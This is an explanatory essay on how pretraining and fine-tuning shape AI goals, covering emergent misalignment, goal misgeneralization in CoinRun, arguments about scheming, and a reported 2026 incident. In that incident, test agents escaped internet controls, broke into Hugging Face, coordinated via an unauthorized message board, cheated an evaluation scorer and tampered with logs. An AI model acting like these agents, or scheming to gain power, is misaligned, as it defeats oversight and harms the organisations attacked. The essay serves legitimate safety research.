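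All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested the models again on the questions with matching documents, using a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The ordinary model now chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on positive documents.

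The effect of pretraining may have persisted partly because post-training included few examples like the test questions. According to Tice and colleagues, most of the safety examples in post-training concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the effect would survive fine-tuning aimed at the situations in the test.

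Two of the results conflict with the simple Bayesian picture. In one, the model trained on negative documents started out more misaligned than the ordinary model but was less misaligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to represent it.

Adding 500 million tokens of these documents at the very end of pretraining changed the models more than spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout. An exact Bayesian learner would not give later text more weight. After post-training, the two schedules for the positive documents gave similar rates of misaligned choices, 15.2% for the late documents and 13.2% for those spread throughout.

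All four models had the same architecture and post-training, so this experiment is fairly direct evidence that pretraining data can determine how a model behaves. But each model came from a single training run, so although chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 percentage points, it could explain the 6-point increase from negative documents. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over many steps, which models of this size can't do well.

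### When narrow fine-tuning changes a model broadly

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside the topics it covers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on examples of insecure code and found that it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that they used 6,000 examples, and that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

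Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the apparent intent behind the code in the fine-tuning data determined whether the change happened. But code examples give no direct evidence about how to answer a question on politics, so they can't by themselves explain why the change spread so far.

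One explanation is that the model treats the fine-tuning data as evidence about the kind of person writing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes a version of this explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona, or type of character, that the model had already learned to represent.

In a Bayesian version of the argument, the author could be helpful, malicious in general, or malicious only when writing code. Insecure code is evidence against the helpful author, but the two malicious authors are equally likely to write it. If pretraining made the generally malicious author ten times as probable as the selective one, the odds are still 10 to 1 after 6,000 examples of insecure code. The security course changes the result because a helpful author would also write insecure code for teaching. Nobody has measured such odds in a real model, so this only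 illustrates how pretraining could determine the outcome.

### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is much easier to learn than misalignment confined to one topic (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). Soligo and colleagues measured how efficient and how stable each solution is. If stability here means flatness, their finding resembles the preference that Liu, Xie and colleagues found in pretraining.

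Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They hoped to find a run that had learned the training data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on other questions. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers. Narrow solutions may still exist, since all the runs could have ended near the same solution.

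Zhang and colleagues could explain 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores after the narrow fine-tuning using only the internal activations that each question had produced in the starting model. But different fine-tuning datasets gave different patterns of scores on the same questions, so the starting model didn't determine the scores alone.

Nadaf tested the persona account by intervening inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model processed identical text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations between the two runs gave a few directions associated with the reckless persona. The directions from four unrelated topics, including code, overlapped far more than random directions would.

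Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used a structure already in the model. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because Nadaf started from an instruction-trained model, and either pretraining or instruction training could have created the structure. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so we can't conclude that it would have learned a narrow solution if the broad one had been unavailable.

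Nadaf found that the loss had about seven times as much curvature along the persona directions as along comparison directions. This rules out unusual flatness as an explanation for why fine-tuning moves a model so easily along the persona directions. It doesn't contradict Soligo and colleagues, who compared the solutions that fine-tuning reaches.

### Replications and objections

Several groups reproduced emergent misalignment in 2026, but not always with the original pattern. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code in an educational setting. The persona account is best supported when the educational setting reduces misalignment, but that effect was absent from these answers and may have been reversed. A small difference in the expected direction did appear in the first step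 of training. The 14-billion-parameter model may be too small to show the effect clearly.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the fine-tuning data. They used the model's activations before harmful fine-tuning to measure the distance between each test prompt and the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation.

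The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model were only inferring the author's character, such changes should matter less.

Li and colleagues' argument against the persona account relies on a comparison with models that were told in a prompt to act evil. On average, the harmfulness of those models' answers was almost unrelated to distance, but the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while in Gemma the two correlations had opposite signs.

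Their results are evidence against a single "misalignment direction" that all harmful fine-tuning uses. If there were one, removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code should have lowered the share of misaligned answers from a model trained on bad medical advice. Instead, the share rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

Li and colleagues give the fine-tuning data a larger role than the persona account does, but their explanation still depends on earlier training. That training determines which prompts the model represents as similar before the harmful fine-tuning begins. They tested several model families, but these differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the tests can't separate the effects of the two.

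Surface features of the fine-tuning data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

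*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Some of the effect may come from forgetting earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, so bad content can't fully explain the effect.

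A model can also behave in a broadly misaligned way without any change to its parameters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), eight examples of bad advice in the prompt caused this behavior. When the prompt presented them as demonstrations of how to answer, 32% to 34% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 1% when it presented the same advice as documents. Earlier training must already have made both kinds of response possible, and the framing changed how often the model gave each.

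*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the starting model affects how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. The researchers first used 8,000 pieces of ordinary web text to train a model to respond as it would by default when a prompt gave it a persona, such as a playful mentor. They then trained it under the same prompt to exploit flaws in how a task was scored.

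Without the first stage, this behavior remained partly confined to the persona prompt. Adding the first stage lowered the researchers' measure of confinement in all nine of their conditions, including from 18.5 points to −0.1 for the playful mentor and from 34.6 to 2.0 for a competitive persona. The harmful training data was the same with and without the first stage, so the difference in how far the behavior spread came from the model's state when that training began.

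Changing the pretraining data has not yet prevented emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that their positive documents about AI did not protect a model from it, even though the documents had greatly reduced misaligned choices on the original test. Pretraining can therefore improve a model's default behavior without limiting how broadly the model generalizes from harmful fine-tuning.

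## Which goal a model pursues in situations training did not cover

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system according to the results of its actions. Such a system can behave as if it had a goal, meaning that a single goal explains its behavior across many situations. But several goals may explain its behavior in training equally well and still lead to different actions in new situations.

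### Why identical conduct leaves goals tied

The argument that inductive bias decides between such goals has four steps:

1. Reward depends on what a system does, whatever goal lies behind it.
2. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same reward, so training provides no evidence for one over the other.
3. More situations of the same kind don't help, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.
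4. In a new situation where the goals lead to different actions, the outcome depends on inductive bias, just as the conditional prior determines a learner's beliefs about inputs its data never contains.

Reinforcement learning doesn't explicitly compute likelihoods, but one common version has a Bayesian interpretation. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that if training also penalizes a model for moving away from its starting behavior, the reward acts as evidence and the starting model as the prior. With a penalty based on KL divergence, the ideal result for two courses of action A and B is

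P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β )

Here P₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the rule about odds from the first section, with reward in place of log-likelihood. If A and B earn the same reward, the odds between them stay at their starting value.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard example of goal misgeneralization. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions.

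The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A goal of reaching the wall would also explain this behavior, so Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on levels with a wall it could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had trained on the same levels but learned different substitutes for the coin, which the researchers attribute to different inductive biases.

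In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in training had favored color over shape.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" predicts that a system will learn a proxy goal when the proxy relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

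These agents still pursued a goal in unfamiliar levels. To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability, Langosco and colleagues compared whether a system's path was better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule with no aim. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behavior for an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 7% for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed.

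An agent that ignores the coin still often gets it by accident, so raw success rates can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while the baseline got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Another agent, which kept learning on the test levels without reward information, did go back for coins it had missed.

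### How many distinguishing levels it takes

A little variety in the coin's position during training can be enough to make the agent pursue the coin rather than its usual location. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent generalized much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

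Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured the threshold more carefully. They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can cost the agent reward, and they varied the share of such levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10. The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training began to produce the intended behavior, along with the earlier CoinRun result:

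| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| CoinRun | Get the coin | Go right | 2% or less |

Below these shares the agents performed well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones.

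These thresholds differ from the one for rare inputs, where an ideal Bayesian learner needs a certain number of relevant examples, whatever their share of the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated new levels throughout training, so longer runs contained more distinguishing levels. Yet much longer training helped only slightly in the cheese-on-a-dish environment, the only one for which they report this result, possibly because an agent collects its own experience. Once it reliably runs to the corner, it seldom reaches cheese elsewhere, so it rarely receives the reward that would teach it to look there. They did not test this explanation.

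Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when only a small share of levels are distinguishing. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training can therefore end with this policy if α ≤ ε. If 1% of the levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it could lose most of the available reward in a setting where every level is distinguishing. The theorem does not model inductive bias, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

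The proposed remedy, regret-based training, changes the training data. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns on a level and the most it could have earned. An automated adversary searches for levels with high regret, and the agent then trains on them. An agent that goes to the corner instead of the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. In theory, a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels.

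The practical methods were less reliable but usually beat ordinary training. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all of them produced the intended behavior in the cheese-in-the-corner maze. The most advanced method succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. In the keys-and-chests environment, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score from past attempts. All these methods also depend on developers being able to give the right reward once they find a distinguishing situation.

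### Models that behave well for other reasons

A model is scheming if it behaves well in training to serve other aims, for instance to get deployed and gain power later. Moving the coin would not expose such a model. If it recognized that it was in training and that coins earned reward, it would collect them wherever they were.

For a perfect schemer, then, the likelihoods are equal on every training example it recognizes as training. It can be distinguished only in situations where it believes misbehaving would succeed. Scheming takes far more ability than the CoinRun agents had, since the model has to understand its own training and plan around it.

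Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares four kinds of model that could earn high reward. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the model might value:

- the gold coins in that episode, as intended;
- something else that closely tracks collecting them;
- the reward itself;
- almost any long-term outcome that more power would help it bring about, in which case it is a schemer.

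The counting argument is that many different goals could motivate scheming, while the other kinds of model need fairly specific goals. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and we should expect training to find one unless something else prevents it.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this inference as it stands, because it treats all high-reward models as equally likely. He compares it to guessing that Bob went to a Chinese restaurant because his town has ten of them for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the variety of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take scheming seriously without assigning it a probability, though he calls this version unprincipled and informal.

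He also shows how training could overcome this even if scheming goals vastly outnumber the rest. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates. Then 100 extra steps would be enough, out of perhaps a million in a large run. But a step can favor non-schemers only if they do better in some respect that training selects for. If both kinds of model earn the same reward and training doesn't favor either in any other way, more steps won't change the ratio.

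### The case against counting

Belrose and Pope reject both versions of the counting argument, pointing out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet trained networks generalize to new problems.

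Networks can also represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained classifiers to find such solutions. These classifiers scored under 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training on the same training data reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not end at them.

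Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when nothing is known to favor one of them. Under this rule, an event's probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously in future AI is very low, perhaps 0.1% or less.

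The parody succeeds against arguments that count every function equally, and the very uneven prior of random networks is another reason not to count that way. But good generalization within the training distribution is weak evidence against scheming. The addition test used new problems of the same kind as the training problems. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels of the kind it trained on, and that success didn't reveal which goal it had learned.

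A commenter under the essay used CoinRun to make a better objection to the counting argument. When the coin's position was randomized in a few percent of levels, the agent learned to seek the coin, even though countless strange rules still fit the training data.

Another commenter replied that a proper count has to weight goals by their simplicity, which makes the counting argument and the simplicity argument versions of the same argument. Suppose 100 bits specify a model. A rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2^80 models, about a thousand times as many as the 2^70 that contain a 30-bit rule. This count no longer implies that networks fail to generalize, because simple rules that do generalize get most of the weight.

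This reply answers the parody but leaves open whether training is more likely to produce schemers than the alternatives. For that to be true, schemers would have to occupy more of a real network's parameter space, after weighting for how training moves through it, and nobody has measured this. The 2026 post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument, which applies only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Evidence about inductive bias could be such a reason.

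Belrose and Pope argue that the evidence already points against scheming, because networks favor smooth functions and a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. This is a reason for some doubt about scheming, but language models also learn to give very different answers when a single word such as "not" is added or removed, so a bias toward smooth functions can't rule out sharp changes that training makes useful.

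They also object to the idea that a network stores its goal in a separate "slot" that training could fill with almost anything. In their view, networks learn many habits that different situations trigger, and people attribute goals to the result. This weakens any argument based on counting the goals that could fill the slot. But the training data still doesn't settle what a model does in new situations, because two sets of habits can also agree throughout training and differ elsewhere. The agent would still miss the coin if "go right" were a habit rather than a goal.

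### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

If many goals can motivate scheming, training could pick a very simple one. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity might matter. It could contribute to reward, because a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses. Or it could be an extra criterion, meaning an inductive bias that leads training to favor simpler goals even when simplicity makes no difference to reward.

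Carlsmith finds the contribution to reward more convincing but estimates that it is tiny. If a trillion-parameter model used 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept would take about a million parameters. Leaving one out would then save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to imitate it. The remaining difference is in how many parameters it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model had 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label could pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible label would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

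The same 50 bits could be decisive if training used simplicity as a criterion in addition to reward. If a goal's prior probability halves with every additional bit, a 50-bit advantage gives the schemer odds of about 10^15 to 1, and those odds would remain if both goals earned equal reward. If each relevant example gave half a bit of evidence against the schemer, 100 examples would cancel that advantage. The saving's share of the model's capacity is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Its importance depends on whether training really weights goals this way, which Carlsmith declines to assume, and whether anything in training distinguishes the goals.

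Simplicity arguments also imply that if training searched hard for the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximize hydrogen, just because hydrogen happened to have a short label. Carlsmith doubts this and considers a goal connected to training more plausible. But the intended goal and the reward are also prominent in training, so if prominence makes a goal easier to learn, non-schemers that pursue either one also become more likely.

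Scheming may also have disadvantages, because a schemer has to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect, which could take additional parameters and computation. Carlsmith thinks training might favor models that avoid this extra reasoning even if they are considerably worse in other ways, and calls this a key source of hope.

### One kind of conduct, three motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 to predict which motives training will produce. It follows the consequences of a language model's actions instead of counting goals. A "cognitive pattern" is anything inside the language model that helps choose its actions. Mallen and Shlegeris predict that a pattern is more likely to drive behavior after deployment if the actions it produces in training cause training to keep it.

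A follow-up by one of the two, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that do well by this standard:

| Pattern | What it aims for | Likely conduct after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or its own continued influence | Seeks high scores, if necessary by new means |
| Schemer | Long-term power, for almost any further goal | Cooperates until it can gain power |
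| Kludge | A collection of proxies that worked in training | Repeats familiar tricks, and is less likely to carry out unprecedented plans |

At their best, all three patterns behave identically in training, even exploiting the same flaws in how tasks are scored (reward hacking). Seeing a model reward hack therefore doesn't show which pattern is responsible, though the three would pose very different risks in a more capable model.

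The model narrows the candidates to those that training would reinforce, roughly as a likelihood does. It doesn't distinguish among candidates that training reinforces equally, so a forecast still needs a prior over them. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own aims, or exchanges ideas with other systems during deployment, might change its motives in ways that selection during training doesn't explain.

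### Does pretraining already cover these situations?

One objection to the equal-likelihood argument is that language models have read much more than it assumes. Their training text describes people being honest, cheating, seeking power and declining it in a huge variety of situations, whereas the CoinRun agent saw coins in only one kind of place.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a frog living where nearly all small black dots are flies. Evolution can't distinguish "snap at flies" from "snap at black dots" there, but they argue that this isn't a problem, because selection only has to produce good behavior in the situations the animal is likely to meet. The difference would still matter to a frog in a place where most black dots weren't flies.

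Varied training data helps only if it includes situations where the candidate goals lead to different behavior. CoinRun's levels differed widely in layout, and the agent still learned to go right. Text in which people keep promises is evidence about what people write, and it can shape how a model begins later training, but it isn't direct evidence about what the model will do when it has a real chance to escape oversight after rewards have shaped its conduct. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which patterns from the training data gain influence in unfamiliar situations.

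### Small differences in reward

Goals that seem to perform equally well in training may differ slightly. A model pursuing a proxy goal will occasionally get a worse result, a scheming model will sometimes misjudge whether it is in training, and extra planning takes computation. Even a small disadvantage could add up over a very long training run.

This objection is sound for an ideal Bayesian learner if the total evidence outweighs the prior. But experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that practical training can fall far short of this ideal.

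Rewards are also noisy. Suppose two goals earn average rewards that differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward for a single episode has a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer would need about two million episodes with each goal for the difference to be twice its standard error. The developer could tell the goals apart much sooner by testing situations in which they lead to different behavior.

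Small differences can favor the wrong goal, too. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often scored higher on the true reward when they trained on a proxy. If a scorer sometimes accepts cheating, a model that seeks high scores will score higher than an honest one, and more data would then favor the score-seeker more strongly.

### A prior learned from human text

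Another objection to arguments about simplicity is that pretraining may shape a language model's prior over goals more than its architecture does. The model has been trained on trillions of words before reinforcement learning starts, so it may most easily adopt goals that people have and write about. It would then be unlikely to adopt a goal such as maximizing hydrogen, even if that goal had a very short description.

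This is probably right about where much of the bias comes from, and it limits what we can learn about language models from CoinRun, since the CoinRun agents learned only from the game. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices even on questions with no matching documents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that Starace tried to use this kind of influence deliberately, by giving agents descriptions of their task in ordinary language.

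But the objection only moves the inductive bias to an earlier stage, and the preference that pretraining leaves behind may not be benign. Human text also includes job applicants who flatter, politicians who deceive, and fictional machines that hide their intentions until they can act on them. Emergent misalignment shows that a little further training can bring out a character nobody intended. Architecture and optimizer also matter where the text gives no guidance.

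### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Most evidence about learned goals comes from small agents in simple games, but an incident in July 2026 involved much larger systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

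*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Wijk and Cotra work there, Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole ExploitGym evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

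The agents were clearly capable, and OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This looks like goal misgeneralization. If scorers in training had accepted only honest solutions, the goals "solve the task" and "satisfy the scorer" would have earned the same reward, and inductive bias could have favored the second. The two goals would then have led to different actions only in the evaluation.

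But training might have rewarded the behavior. If earlier tasks had flawed scorers that gave cheating high marks, the agents were doing more of what had worked. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization, because a system that exploits a badly specified reward scores well by that reward, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly by the reward it was trained on. The behavior could also be a mixture of the two, if training rewarded small cheats and the models generalized from those to breaking into another company.

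All these explanations predict that agents will work hard to fool a scorer, so seeing them do it barely changes the relative odds of the explanations. The 1,200 agents shared models and messages, so they provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent training runs would. The incident also doesn't show which of the three patterns in the behavioral selection model the agents fit, since a fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge might all attack a scorer.

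Evidence about training is missing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, while the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists dates from June 26 to July 13. Both periods start too late to show how the behavior arose. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the behavior emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in.

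METR wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Training records could show how often cheating succeeded and what reward it earned. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the rewarded cheats. If the new models still attacked the scorer, those rewards could not be the whole explanation. Inductive bias, including whatever the models learned in pretraining, would then be a more likely cause.
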